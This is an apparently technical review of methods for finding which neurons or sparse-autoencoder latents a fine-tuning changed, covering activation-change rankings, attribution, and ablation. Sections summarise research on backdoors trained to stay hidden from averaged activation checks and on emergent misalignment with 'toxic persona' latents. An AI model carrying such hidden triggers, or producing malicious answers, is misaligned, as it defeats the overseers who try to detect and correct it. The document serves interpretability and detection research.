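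In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 3 12B to choose consistently risky or consistently safe options. In one version they adapted only the matrix of write vectors in a single layer. Layer 22 gave the best results, and worked about as well as adapting every layer. All later layers in that model keep their original weights, so any change in the final layer's activations originates in layer 22. A ranking of final-layer units by change in average activation would therefore list only units whose own weights training did not change.

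### Important changes that the average hides

The same experiment shows the opposite error. Nothing before layer 22 changed, and neither did the weights that determine that layer's activations, so every MLP neuron in layer 22 has exactly the same activation in both models on the same text. The ranking would score each of them zero, although that layer holds everything the model learned. Ranking output coordinates would detect this change, because they include the new write vectors.

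A unit can gain influence even if its activation and write vector do not change, because a later layer may respond differently to its output. Chen, Zhu and Wang's derivation allows for this because a unit's attribution changes during training partly through its activations and partly through its sensitivity. They also argue that for a task entirely new to the model, the neurons that seem important before fine-tuning differ drastically from those that govern the task afterwards. A researcher who wants to add sensitivities to Lee's ranking therefore has to choose whether to measure them in the original model or the fine-tuned one.

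Averaging creates another blind spot. Over many inputs, a unit's average attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta a\,s]=\mathbb{E}[\Delta a]\;\mathbb{E}[s]+\mathrm{Cov}(\Delta a,s)$$

Even multiplying the average change by the average sensitivity misses the covariance, which measures how much the two vary together. Suppose a unit's activation rises by 2 on questions about pumps, where its sensitivity is +0.5, and falls by 2 on questions about valves, where its sensitivity is −0.5. With equal numbers of each question, both averages are zero, yet the change raises $y$ by 1 on every question.

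LoRA can easily produce changes that cancel out in the mean. *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that each column of $B$ is a fixed direction, and the matching row of $A$ determines how strongly the adapter adds it on a given input. That strength can be positive on one input and negative on another. The study of safety neurons used the root mean square instead of the mean, which avoids the cancellation but still does not account for sensitivity.

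Averaging also makes rare changes look small. If a unit's activation rises by 5 on the one token that names a particular system and stays the same on the answer's other 49 tokens, its average change is only 0.1, so it ranks below a unit that rises by 0.2 on every token. Facts tend to matter at a few tokens, while style can affect all of them, so ranking by average change favours units involved in style.

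Research on backdoors shows that an average can miss what a model has learned. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted several in a 4-billion-weight Qwen model. In some versions, they penalised the model during training for departing from the base model on prompts without the trigger. The average activation change on ordinary text gave little sign of the backdoor in those versions. Their best method for comparing weights still ranked a word naming the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings, which included the penalised versions. Lee's model was trained without such a penalty, but the average will also miss knowledge that nobody tried to hide if the test questions rarely require it.

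Lee also restricts the search to the final MLP block, because its closeness to the output should make learned features easy to detect and because fixing the layer in advance avoids many comparisons. The second reason is statistically sound, but the first holds only for some purposes. Minder and colleagues examined four depths in two small models and found that the last layer gave the clearest list of words related to the training subject. But adding the activation difference back into the model moved its text towards the training data most effectively at the middle layer, and less effectively at deeper ones. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the best single layer to train was layer 22 for risky or safe choices, layer 15 for identifying Tokyo behind a code name and layer 2 for a numerical function. The final layer is therefore a good place to see which words an adapted model has become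 more likely to produce, but the useful change may have happened elsewhere.

### The constant shift left by narrow fine-tuning

The average change in activation captures what fine-tuning does on every input, but not how its effect varies between inputs. Minder and colleagues studied the common part by itself, comparing 33 narrowly fine-tuned models with the models they came from. The original models had between 1 and 32 billion weights and included Gemma 3 1B, the model Lee used. Twenty of the 33 fine-tuned models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, for example about baking cakes.

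The researchers ran each pair of models on 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning. At the middle layer, they subtracted the base model's residual stream from the adapted model's and averaged the difference separately for each of the first five tokens. They then read these average vectors in three ways:

- **Logit lens.** They applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the vector, as though it were already at the last layer, and listed the tokens with the highest scores.
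- **Patchscope.** They gave the model a prompt in which every word repeats, replaced the activation at the last position with a scaled copy of the vector, and recorded which tokens the model predicted next.
- **Steering.** They added a scaled copy of the vector at every position while the model answered an unrelated request.

The results were easy to interpret. For a Gemma 3 1B model trained on the cake documents, Patchscope's top tokens included "Culinary". When steered, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with text that resembled a baking manual. Across the groups of models, 20 to 80 percent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens related to the training subject.

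An AI agent that saw these readouts and could send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91 percent of the models. An agent without the readouts did so for 39 percent, even with 50 prompts. The readouts were less informative about details. The agent that saw them scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30 percent of the models. For the false-fact models, such a score meant recovering some of the specific claims.

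Minder and colleagues suggest that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can predict them better by representing baking on every input. To test this, they replaced the part of the adapted model's activations that lay along the shift with the corresponding part of the base model's. All three models they tested, including Gemma 3 1B, got worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. On unrelated text, two of the three improved. Gemma got slightly worse, by about as much as when they replaced other directions.

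Mixing ordinary text into the training data gives some evidence that a model can learn much of what it is taught without a large shift in average activation. Adding one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the shift considerably. In a Llama model with 1 billion weights, acceptance of the false facts fell along with it. In Gemma 3 1B and a small Qwen model, the shift also shrank as the researchers added more ordinary text, but acceptance of the false facts fell much less.

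Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their LoRA-trained models. They collected the vectors that an adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors lay along a single line, though some may have pointed in opposite directions because the comparison ignored sign. For the model trained to play safe, the line's top tokens included "cautious" and "lowering".

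A shift of this kind can improve a model's score considerably. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats fine-tuning and steering as two ways of adding a vector to the activations. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), trained steering vectors gave most models gains on mathematics problems similar to those from full fine-tuning. The paper's working assumption is that such a vector can only amplify features the model already has. A single fixed vector also has little room for hundreds of separate facts about a reactor. Its effects can still depend on the input, since later layers combine it with the other information they receive. Wang and colleagues reproduced a backdoor, which by definition responds to a trigger, with a vector they always added at the last token.

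Lee's six units are the ones whose average activation changed most, measured at the output of the last MLP block over reactor questions. They may therefore reflect the subject of the training data or GPT-4o's phrasing, since all the training answers shared both.

The shift may be weaker in Lee's model. Minder and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, far more text than Lee used, and the shift shrank when they used fewer documents. It was also almost absent in three models that other researchers had adapted to biomedical, food and satellite images using more varied data. Lee could test for the shift by repeating the ranking on recipes or news reports. If the same six units ranked highest, their average change would not be specific to reactor questions.

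### Random changes also produce an elbow

Lee's elbow rule keeps the smallest number of units at which the marginal gain falls below 20 to 25 percent of the first step. Random changes would produce a similar result, so the rule does not show that the units it keeps are special.

Suppose that the 1,152 changes are independent draws from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The top six are 0.52 percent of the units. Solving $2Q(t)=6/1152$, where $Q(t)$ is the probability of a draw above $t$, puts the cutoff at $t\approx2.79$. With $\varphi$ for the normal density, the draws beyond the cutoff have an expected share of the total squared change of

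$$2\left[t\,\varphi(t)+Q(t)\right]\approx2\left[2.79\times0.00805+0.00260\right]\approx0.050$$

Six units chosen from random numbers would therefore hold about 5 percent of the total, nearly ten times their proportional share. Their sorted sizes would bend as well:

| Rank | Expected size | Gap to the next | Gap as a share of the first gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | 0.27 | 100% |
| 2 | 3.20 | 0.14 | 53% |
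| 3 | 3.06 | 0.10 | 37% |
| 4 | 2.96 | 0.08 | 29% |
| 5 | 2.88 | 0.06 | 23% |
| 6 | 2.82 | 0.05 | 20% |

If a "step" means the gap between neighbours in the sorted list, the rule would stop at about five or six units on this average curve. It could stop earlier or later for an individual set of draws, but it would typically pick out a handful of "key" units even though no distinct group exists.

The random draws here represent real changes, not measurement error. Even if Lee had measured every change perfectly, some would be the largest, and the sorted list would flatten after them. Lee's charts cover only the 12 most affected units, so they cannot show whether the top six stand apart from the other 1,146. The share of the total squared change that comes from the top six would be more informative. A share of 50 percent would rule out the Gaussian explanation, though a few coordinates with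 naturally large scales could also produce a share that high.

### What the rule is good for

Selecting neurons by their change in average activation has practical advantages. It needs only forward passes through the two models and a running average for each neuron, so it works on models too large for the researcher to compute gradients. It also doesn't require deciding in advance which output counts as success. Computing a sensitivity does, and that choice is awkward for a free-form answer of 20 words. Gradients are also accurate only for small changes, and fine-tuning may make large ones.

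Ranking by activation change is a reasonable first filter. It reduces 1,152 candidates to a dozen, which a researcher can test individually. An output coordinate that did not change on any input cannot have contributed to the difference in that layer's output. A more cautious version would use the root mean square, cover every layer and keep a few hundred units. The ranking alone does not establish whether the list contains the units that matter, which researchers have tested by intervening on the units.

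Leaving out sensitivity saved little computation in the reactor study. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes, which is little for a model with a billion weights. In the final layer, Lee hardly needed gradients, because the few weights after it almost determine how each coordinate affects each token's score.

Adding sensitivity helps in only some cases. Petrowitsch and colleagues translated average activation differences into tokens using a matrix of average sensitivities instead of the standard logit lens. This made some backdoors easier to find, but not one that made the model comply with harmful requests. A refined version of the matrix also failed to recover the backdoors that they had trained to leave no trace on ordinary text.

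## Tests of whether selection rules find the units that matter

To score a selection rule, a researcher has to know in advance which neurons hold a given fact, and nobody knows this for an ordinary language model. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) solved this problem in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* by putting facts into neurons they had picked. Later researchers, working with models where the right neurons are unknown, have intervened on the units that a rule selects and checked whether the model's behaviour changes.

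### Facts planted in known neurons

The planted facts were 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. All the models in the study were trained on older text that did not contain these sentences. For each sentence, Chang and colleagues took a fresh copy of the model, chose 1 percent of its neurons at random across all layers, and trained only those neurons' write vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They call this step injection. In a second version, they used 0.1 percent of the neurons.

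A selection method then picks the same percentage of neurons in every layer. Its recall is the share of the injected neurons that it picked. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so an injection at 1 percent uses about 369 of them, and picking 1 percent at random would find about four of those.

Chang and colleagues compared five methods. The simplest multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its write vector and averages the result over the sentence. Integrated gradients adds up the output's sensitivity to a neuron as the activations rise from zero to their actual values. A brute-force method silences each neuron in turn and records how much worse the model predicts the sentence. The other two learn a mask by training a multiplier for every neuron, with an objective that favours keeping the sentence likely while switching off as many neurons as possible.

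| Method | Recall, GPT-2 small, 1% injected | Recall, Pythia-6.9B, 0.1% injected |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask, near-binary | 49.5% | 46.4% |
| Learned mask, graded | 48.1% | 48.5% |
| Silencing each neuron | 24.9% | – |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5% | 29.3% |
| Activation size | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Random | 1.0% | 0.1% |

In GPT-2 small, the near-binary mask found about 182 of the 369 injected neurons, integrated gradients about 76 and activation size about 11. The gap was much narrower in Pythia-6.9B, where activation size beat integrated gradients and came within 15 points of both masks. Model size alone does not explain the narrower gap, because when 1 percent of the same Pythia model was injected, activation size found only 7.9 percent of the neurons and integrated gradients 12.8 percent. How well a rule that needs little compute finds the injected neurons can therefore depend on how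 concentrated the planted fact is.

The activation rule in this test uses the size of an activation in one model, not its change between two, so its recall can't be used to judge Lee's rule. Ranking neurons by activation change would probably do little better than guessing here, because Chang and colleagues trained only write vectors, which don't affect their own neurons' activations. Any change in the input from earlier layers would affect the injected neurons and their neighbours alike. A fair test of Lee's rule would also require training the chosen neurons' input weights.

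The known answer may also include neurons that contribute little. The training signal for a write vector is proportional to its neuron's activation, so an injected neuron that stays close to zero throughout the sentence learns almost nothing. A method that correctly leaves out such a neuron still loses recall. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some injected neurons may not contribute, and they regard the 0.1 percent version as a partial remedy because a model with fewer trainable neurons is more likely to need them all.

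### Deleting text that a model had memorised

Since injection is artificial, Chang and colleagues added a second test using text that the models had memorised in their original training. They collected 505 such passages for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, software licences and postal addresses. For each passage, they silenced the neurons that a method had selected and measured how many of the passage's tokens the model still predicted correctly. They also measured the damage to the other memorised passages, because a precise method should erase only the target passage.

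In Pythia-6.9B, silencing the 0.5 percent of neurons per layer that the near-binary mask ranked highest cut accuracy on the chosen passage by 57.7 percentage points and on the other passages by 14.7. Integrated gradients erased less but was more selective, with losses of 32.3 and 4.9 points. Activation size erased less than integrated gradients and was also less selective, with losses of 26.8 and 8.1 points. Silencing random sets of the same size lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points on either measure, so every method found neurons that mattered for the chosen passage, though silencing them also reduced accuracy on the others.

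In GPT-2 XL, silencing the neurons for one address also damaged other addresses, and there was similar confusion among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The mask may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts, in which case no selection method could separate them. Facts about different systems in the same reactor may well overlap in the same way.

The deletion test is also relevant to Lee's decision to search only the final layer. In GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues silenced the top 0.1 percent of neurons in each of 47 layers, about 300 in all, and compared this with silencing the same number in a single layer. Spreading the 300 across layers erased the chosen passage more effectively than concentrating them in any one layer except the first in the comparison, where silencing them also badly damaged recall of the other memorised passages. Fine-tuned knowledge may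 be distributed differently from passages memorised word for word, but the result gives no reason to expect that searching one layer would be enough.

### Ranking by change, then testing each candidate

The best-known use of activation change as a selection rule comes from research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad advice in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, then looked for the internal changes responsible for the misalignment. (This is not the Wang who trained Gemma to make risky choices.)

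Their units were latents of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent a model's activations using a small number of active features, or latents. Each latent is a direction across many neurons. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and covered the middle layer of GPT-4o. The team first ran the models on 44 prompts that tend to draw out malicious answers, ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen after fine-tuning, and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original model with each of these latents and graded the answers. For the strongest latents, they adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10 percent of the answers became incoherent.

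The team kept the ten latents with the strongest effects. Steering with them made the original model misaligned, and steering in the opposite direction reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The strongest latent, which the team named "toxic persona", is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It ranked 10th by activation change, and the others ranked 31st, 55th, 89th, 249th, 269th, 274th, 340th, 401st and 573rd, so keeping only the top six, as Lee did, would have missed all ten.

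These ranks still show that activation change carries some information. If it carried none within the top 1,000, the ten latents would have an average rank of about 500, but their average is 229. The chance that all ten would fall in the top 573 would be 0.573¹⁰, or about 0.4 percent. The other 990 candidates may also have had effects, since ten was only the size of the team's shortlist. The team steered only with latents from the top 1,000, so the experiment can't show how many important latents the first step discarded.

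Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the method on four open models with 7 to 27 billion weights, using a more closely matched comparison. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice in the same field, then ranked latents by the difference between the two copies. This mostly cancels out changes that come only from training on medical or legal text. Even so, most of the top 200 latents had no obvious connection to alignment. Many detected particular tokens or responded to the structure of a prompt or conversation.

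The researchers then read a short description of each latent and chose 126 that sounded relevant, such as ones for sarcasm or manipulation. Steering with 25 of them, or 20 percent, made a well-behaved model misaligned while its answers stayed coherent. A latent's rank by activation change did not correlate with the strength of its effect.

Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 latents drawn at random from each model's top 200. The average rate of coherent misalignment was 0.06 to 0.20 percent, depending on the model, against 2.2 to 4.6 percent for the hand-picked candidates. Both groups came from the same pool of large changes, so the difference comes from reading the descriptions. A large change alone was poor evidence that a latent could cause the behaviour. The experiment didn't include random latents from outside the top 200, so it can't show how much narrowing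 the pool to those 200 had already helped.

Steering can show that a latent is capable of producing a behaviour, but not that a particular fine-tuned model relies on it to do so. Steering the strongest latent in Gemma 3 27B raised misalignment to 62 percent, compared with 35 percent from fine-tuning, so steering can push a latent further than fine-tuning did. A latent's power to cause misalignment also did not reliably predict whether suppressing it would remove misalignment from a fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, suppressing the latents that induced the most misalignment failed to correct the fine-tuned models across all three fields.

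In one case, the unit that changed most did have the strongest effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025) reports a search among the 1,000 latents whose activation had fallen most. Restoring the latent with the largest fall corrected the misaligned models best, bringing both misalignment and incoherence below 1 percent in every one of them. This latent is strongly active on the marker that opens each of the model's replies, and OpenAI interprets it as part of the model's normal helpful-assistant persona. The other nine latents in the top ten for correction ranked between 66th and 950th by the size of their fall. Ranking by change can therefore find the most effective unit, but the rank alone isn't enough to tell whether it has done so.

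### Latents ranked by attribution

Two of the OpenAI researchers, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), later wrote in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* that the latents with the largest differences "need not cause the behavior of interest", so the first step of the two-step method may miss the most important ones. They added that the method requires a pair of closely related models, only one of which misbehaves.

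Their alternative needs only the misbehaving model. They chose prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly, and collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers to the same prompts. They calculated each latent's attribution to each answer, using how far the latent's activation was from its usual level instead of a difference between two models. They then subtracted the good answer's attribution from the bad answer's, averaged the differences over the pairs, and kept the 100 latents with the largest averages. The subtraction largely removes the effect of whatever the two answers share, such as the subject of the prompt.

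The 100 latents chosen by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 chosen by activation change, and their average effect was larger. The same was true in a second case study, which used 148 pairs of answers to study a model that sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have. The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it "provocative" because steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory text. It also increased misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable endorsement by 40 percent, the largest increases from any latent on either list.

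This is good evidence for attribution as a selection rule, because the steering test did not use the attribution scores and a separate model graded the results. But the comparison covered only two behaviours, both easy for a grader to recognise. Attribution is also a first-order estimate, so it can be inaccurate for large changes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing mention integrated gradients as one way to refine it.

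They expect selection by activation change to do even worse after fine-tuning that teaches a model many things at once. Fine-tuning on bad advice suits this rule because the training data are narrow and behaviour changes dramatically. Reactor documents are also narrow, but Lee's model learned a short answer style along with the subject.

Attribution would be easy to apply to the reactor model. Lee could sample several answers to each question from the adapted model, have an engineer mark them correct or incorrect, and rank the units by their difference in attribution between the two groups. If each correct answer were paired with an incorrect one of about the same length, units that only control brevity would mostly drop out of the ranking.

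### Neurons for particular cultures

Zhao, Choenni and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, compared rules for selecting ordinary MLP neurons by silencing the neurons each rule chose. This is closer to what Lee intended than the misalignment evidence, which concerns latents and steering. They tested three models that take both images and text. The questions, all in English, covered food, clothing, landmarks and other local knowledge from 25 cultural groups. They used half of the questions to select the neurons and the other half to test the effect of silencing them.

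Each rule selected 1 percent of the neurons for each culture. One took the neurons that fired most often on questions about that culture. An entropy rule favoured neurons that fired for few cultures. A third ranked neurons by how far their firing rate for the culture differed from their average rate across all cultures. Zhao and colleagues' own contrastive rule used the gap between a neuron's firing rates for its top two cultures. The table gives the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for two of the models.

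| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL: same culture | Qwen2.5-VL: other cultures | LLaVA: same culture | LLaVA: other cultures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.19 | – | −0.50 | – |
| Firing rate | +0.96 | +1.07 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| Entropy | +0.56 | +0.61 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Difference from average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Contrastive | −5.52 | −0.64 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

In Qwen2.5-VL, silencing the neurons selected by the two difference-based rules lowered accuracy far more on questions about the chosen culture than on other questions. Pangea, the third model, gave similar results, with losses of 4.20 and 4.33 points on the chosen culture. Selecting the neurons that fired most often did not find culture-specific ones. Silencing these frequently firing neurons changed 17 percent of Qwen2.5-VL's answers, whichever culture the questions were about, but slightly improved its accuracy.

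The order reversed in LLaVA. The entropy rule caused the largest loss on the chosen culture, 4.43 points, but it also caused a loss of 4.44 points on the other cultures, so the neurons it selected were not specific to the chosen culture. Testing only the chosen culture would not have shown this. The two difference rules caused much smaller losses, but mainly on questions about the chosen culture.

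Unlike the misalignment results, these results favour selecting neurons by difference. However, the differences here are between kinds of question put to one model, so they identify neurons that respond more to one culture than to others. Lee measures differences between two models on one kind of question, which include everything that fine-tuning changed, whether or not it relates to reactors. Comparing the fine-tuned model's activations on reactor questions with its activations on other engineering questions would be closer to the selection rules that worked here.

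### Moving weights between models

Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, tested selection by activation change in another way. If the units whose activations differ most between two models account for an ability, copying their weights from the model that has the ability to the one that lacks it should transfer some of that ability. They compared a general Qwen2.5 model with a version specialised in mathematics, which had become worse at science questions in nine languages.

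They ranked the output channels of every attention and MLP matrix, where a channel is one entry of the matrix's output vector. They scored each channel by the absolute difference in its activation, averaged over the answer tokens, so that rises and falls could not cancel. The top 1 percent came to 17,505 channels. In four main comparisons, covering mathematics and science in English and Arabic, only 3.8 to 5.6 percent of these were also among the 1 percent of channels whose weights differed most, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. The overlap exceeded 20 percent in some other languages, but most of the channels whose activity changed most were not the ones whose weights changed most.

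Jin and colleagues pooled the top channels for science in the nine languages, which together held 4.7 percent of the model's weights. They moved those weights part of the way towards their values in the general model. Average accuracy on science rose from 12.3 to 16.0 percent, while accuracy in mathematics hardly fell. The general model scored 25.5 percent on science, so the transfer recovered 28 percent of the 13.2-point gap. Three standard methods for merging models, which do not use activations, reached 13.0 to 13.4 percent.

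The gain over those methods is real, but it may not be a gain in scientific knowledge. The science questions come from GPQA, which gives four options per question, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. A model that scores 12.3 percent must often be failing to give a usable answer. The transferred channels may have raised the score by restoring the model's ability to follow the question format in Thai or Swahili.

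The overlaps between lists support the same conclusion. In the Qwen2.5 pair, 68 percent of the top channels for English mathematics were also top channels for English science, but only 25 percent were top channels for Arabic mathematics. The list depended more on the language of the questions than on their subject. In three pairs of Llama 2 models, the lists for English mathematics, science and code shared between 82 and 89 percent of their channels. Someone who saw only the mathematics list might have wrongly concluded that these channels were specific to mathematics. Lee's reactor units may also not be specific to reactors.

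The transfer itself was also less successful with the Llama 2 models. When Jin and colleagues merged three specialised models into one, their method averaged 41.8 percent across mathematics, science and code, while the standard methods averaged 41.0 to 41.6. Their method's best setting selected the top 90 percent of channels for each ability, so it excluded only 10 percent. They suggest that activation-based selection helps more when two models have diverged substantially, as the Qwen2.5 pair had after extensive further training on mathematics. The specialised Llama 2 models came from ordinary fine-tuning, and Lee's adapted model was fine-tuned less than most.

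### Locating units before and after training

Attribution can also give the wrong list if a researcher calculates it in the wrong version of the model. Chen, Zhu and Wang wanted to choose, before training, which parts of a model to train for a new task. They used attribution to rank the parts of Mistral-7B before and after fine-tuning on four simple tasks, such as working out which of two people in a sentence receives a gift. They ranked whole weight matrices and, separately, single matrix entries, which they call neurons. The top 50 before fine-tuning and the top 50 afterwards shared only 18 to 26 percent of their members.

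They then trained only 20 percent of the individual weights, chosen in several ways. On arithmetic, choosing weights at random gave an accuracy of 43.8 percent, and choosing those ranked highest by attribution in the original model gave 55.8 percent. Accuracy rose to 87.2 percent when they first gave the model a brief trial run on 1 percent of the training data and calculated attribution afterwards. Their own method, which uses the trial run to estimate how each weight's attribution would change with further training, reached 98.8 percent. On Boolean logic questions, attribution in the original model did slightly worse than a random choice, with 87.5 percent against 88.3 percent.

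Even the forecasts shared only 28 to 36 percent of their top 50 with the list from the fine-tuned model. That list is also an attribution ranking, so the overlap measures how well two estimates agree, not whether either has found the true causes. The accuracy figures are firmer evidence, but they show which weights are worth training, and a trained model may rely on different ones.

Lee's rule avoids part of this problem because it uses activations from both the base and adapted models. But anyone who multiplies the changes in activation by sensitivities should take the sensitivities from the adapted model, or at least compare the rankings produced with each model's sensitivities.

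### Uses for a ranking by change

OpenAI's search supports using activation change as a first filter, provided that the filter keeps many latents. The most useful latents ranked tens or hundreds of places down the list, and each had to be tested individually to find out what it did.

The choice of comparison model also affects which neurons are selected. Vetter and colleagues used a second fine-tuned model to cancel the effects of subject matter. For the reactor study, a suitable control would be another copy of Gemma 3 1B, fine-tuned on equally short GPT-4o answers about a different subject, such as chemical plants. Subtracting its activations instead of the base model's would remove most of the changes due to brevity and GPT-4o's phrasing, and leave more of those due to the reactor content.

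A unit can be useful for monitoring a behaviour without causing it. In Wang and colleagues' experiments at OpenAI, the change in the toxic persona latent separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. It also rose noticeably when only 5 percent of the training data was bad, before the team's tests had detected any misalignment. Lee has a similar use in mind for nuclear inspectors. But the OpenAI team could check the signal against many models already known to be aligned or misaligned, whereas Lee has one adapted model and no faulty ones. Before an inspector could rely on the six units, someone would have to train several deliberately flawed reactor models and show that the units' activity distinguishes them from sound ones.

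Lee could also test the selection rule with a fairer version of injection. Lee would train one invented reactor fact into about 180 randomly chosen neurons of Gemma 3 1B, or 0.1 percent of the total, changing their input weights as well as their write vectors. A random pick of 180 neurons would usually include none of the injected ones. If the 180 neurons with the largest activation changes included 60 of them, the rule would have roughly matched what activation size achieved in Pythia-6.9B.

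## What silencing shows and the comparisons it needs

A selection rule only identifies candidate neurons, which researchers usually test by silencing them. The result depends on the value that replaces each neuron's activation and on what the new score is compared with. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit, including the replacement value, the performance measure and the reference inputs.

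### Zeroing does not undo training

Suppose fine-tuning raised the average activation of unit P from 3 to 5 and lowered that of unit Q from 2 to 0.5. Zeroing P removes 5, although fine-tuning added only 2. Zeroing Q lowers it by another 0.5, further in the direction fine-tuning moved it. To reverse the change to Q, a researcher would have to raise it back to 2.

The effect on the answer can be more misleading still. As before, let $y$ be the log-probability of the correct token, and let $y$ have a sensitivity of +0.1 to P and −0.4 to Q:

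| Unit | Base activation | Adapted activation | Effect of training on $y$ | Effect of zeroing | Effect of restoring the base value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 5 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Q | 2 | 0.5 | +0.6 | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Both | – | – | +0.8 | −0.3 | −0.8 |

Three quarters of the improvement came through Q, but a silencing test would single out P and suggest that the model performs better without Q. Something similar may have happened to #941 in the reactor study, the only one of Lee's six units whose average activation fell.

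If the sensitivity $s$ stays the same, the effect of zeroing splits into two parts:

$$-a's=-a\,s-\Delta a\,s$$

Here $a$ is the unit's activation before fine-tuning and $a'$ its activation after. The first part is what the unit already contributed, and the second is what fine-tuning added. Silencing a unit whose activation rose from 50 to 51 may do great harm, but 98 percent of that harm comes from the first part.

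A researcher can estimate the first part by silencing the same units in the base model, then subtract it. This works only if the base model scores high enough for a drop to be measurable. Lee's base model scored so close to zero that silencing could lower its score by almost nothing.

### What each replacement value tests

Zeroing a unit tests how the model behaves when that unit outputs nothing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for the model. For example, an output coordinate that is about 40 on every input carries no information about the question, but zeroing it could do serious damage because the later layers were trained with the 40 in place.

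Replacing the activation with its average over many inputs would leave that coordinate almost unchanged. This replacement removes only a unit's variation across inputs, so it tests whether the model depends on that variation.

Replacing a neuron's activation with its value on another input gives the model the wrong information. For example, while the model works out 132 − 129, a researcher can set chosen neurons to the activations they have on 130 − 129. If the answer moves from 3 towards 1, that is evidence that those neurons carry information about the numbers.

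Replacing a unit's activation with the base model's value on the same input tests what fine-tuning changed. Of the four replacement values, this one is the most relevant to the question about specialised knowledge, because it preserves what the unit did before fine-tuning.

These choices can make the measured effect several times larger or smaller. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, replaced the activations of neurons important for formal reasoning in Qwen2.5-32B, then tested the model on other formal reasoning tasks. Accuracy fell by 32.9 percentage points with values from another input, 8.0 with averages and 6.2 with zeros. The first figure is so high because the replacement values push the model towards a wrong answer. None of the three figures measures how much reasoning ability the neurons hold. Zeroing is also not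 always the mildest option, since on language tasks it lowered accuracy by 8.5 points and averaging lowered it by 6.2.

### Damage from unfamiliar values

*Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) describes two ways that silencing a neuron can lower a model's score. Silencing removes the information the neuron supplied, and it may also give the rest of the network a value outside the range it normally receives. The second effect could lower the score even if the neuron's information were useless.

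Their experiments allow a rough estimate of this second effect. They held a random half of the neurons in Mistral 7B's attention blocks each at a constant value. Any constant removes all of a neuron's information about the input, so every constant would do equal harm if lost information were the only cause. The intact model predicted the next token correctly 60.1 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 48.0 percent with neurons held at zero, 49.7 percent with each at its average and 51.3 percent with each at its most common value. More than a quarter of the 12-point loss from zeroing therefore came from the choice of zero rather than the missing information.

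The gap was modest because most attention neurons have activations centred near zero. It could be much larger for units that normally stay far from zero.

Values that are normal for each neuron can still do harm in combination. When Pochinkov and colleagues substituted activations from random characters, random tokens or generated text, Mistral's accuracy fell to between 18 and 27 percent. *Size-Matched Nulls* cites earlier work in which patching part of an activation changed a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway instead of the one that normally carried the feature. Restoring base values carries some of this risk, because the adapted model's other units also changed during fine-tuning. A researcher can check for this by also restoring random units to their base values.

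### Restoring the change and inserting it

Two experiments test the learned change directly. Restoring the units' base values in the adapted model tests whether the change is necessary, and inserting their adapted values in the base model tests whether it is sufficient. Let $S_B$ and $S_A$ be the scores of the base and adapted models, $S_{A\leftarrow B}$ the adapted model's score with base values restored, and $S_{B\leftarrow A}$ the base model's score with adapted values inserted. Then

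$$\text{share removed}=\frac{S_A-S_{A\leftarrow B}}{S_A-S_B},\qquad \text{share reproduced}=\frac{S_{B\leftarrow A}-S_B}{S_A-S_B}$$

In the earlier example, the base model scored 40 and the adapted model 60. If restoring the units' base values in the adapted model lowers its score to 50, half the gain depends on the change in those units. Making the same change in the base model might raise its score only to 44, which is a fifth of the gain. This would suggest that the units work with other parts that fine-tuning also changed. If the change instead reproduced much of the gain in the base model, but undoing it in the adapted model removed little, this would suggest that other parts of the adapted model can do the same job.

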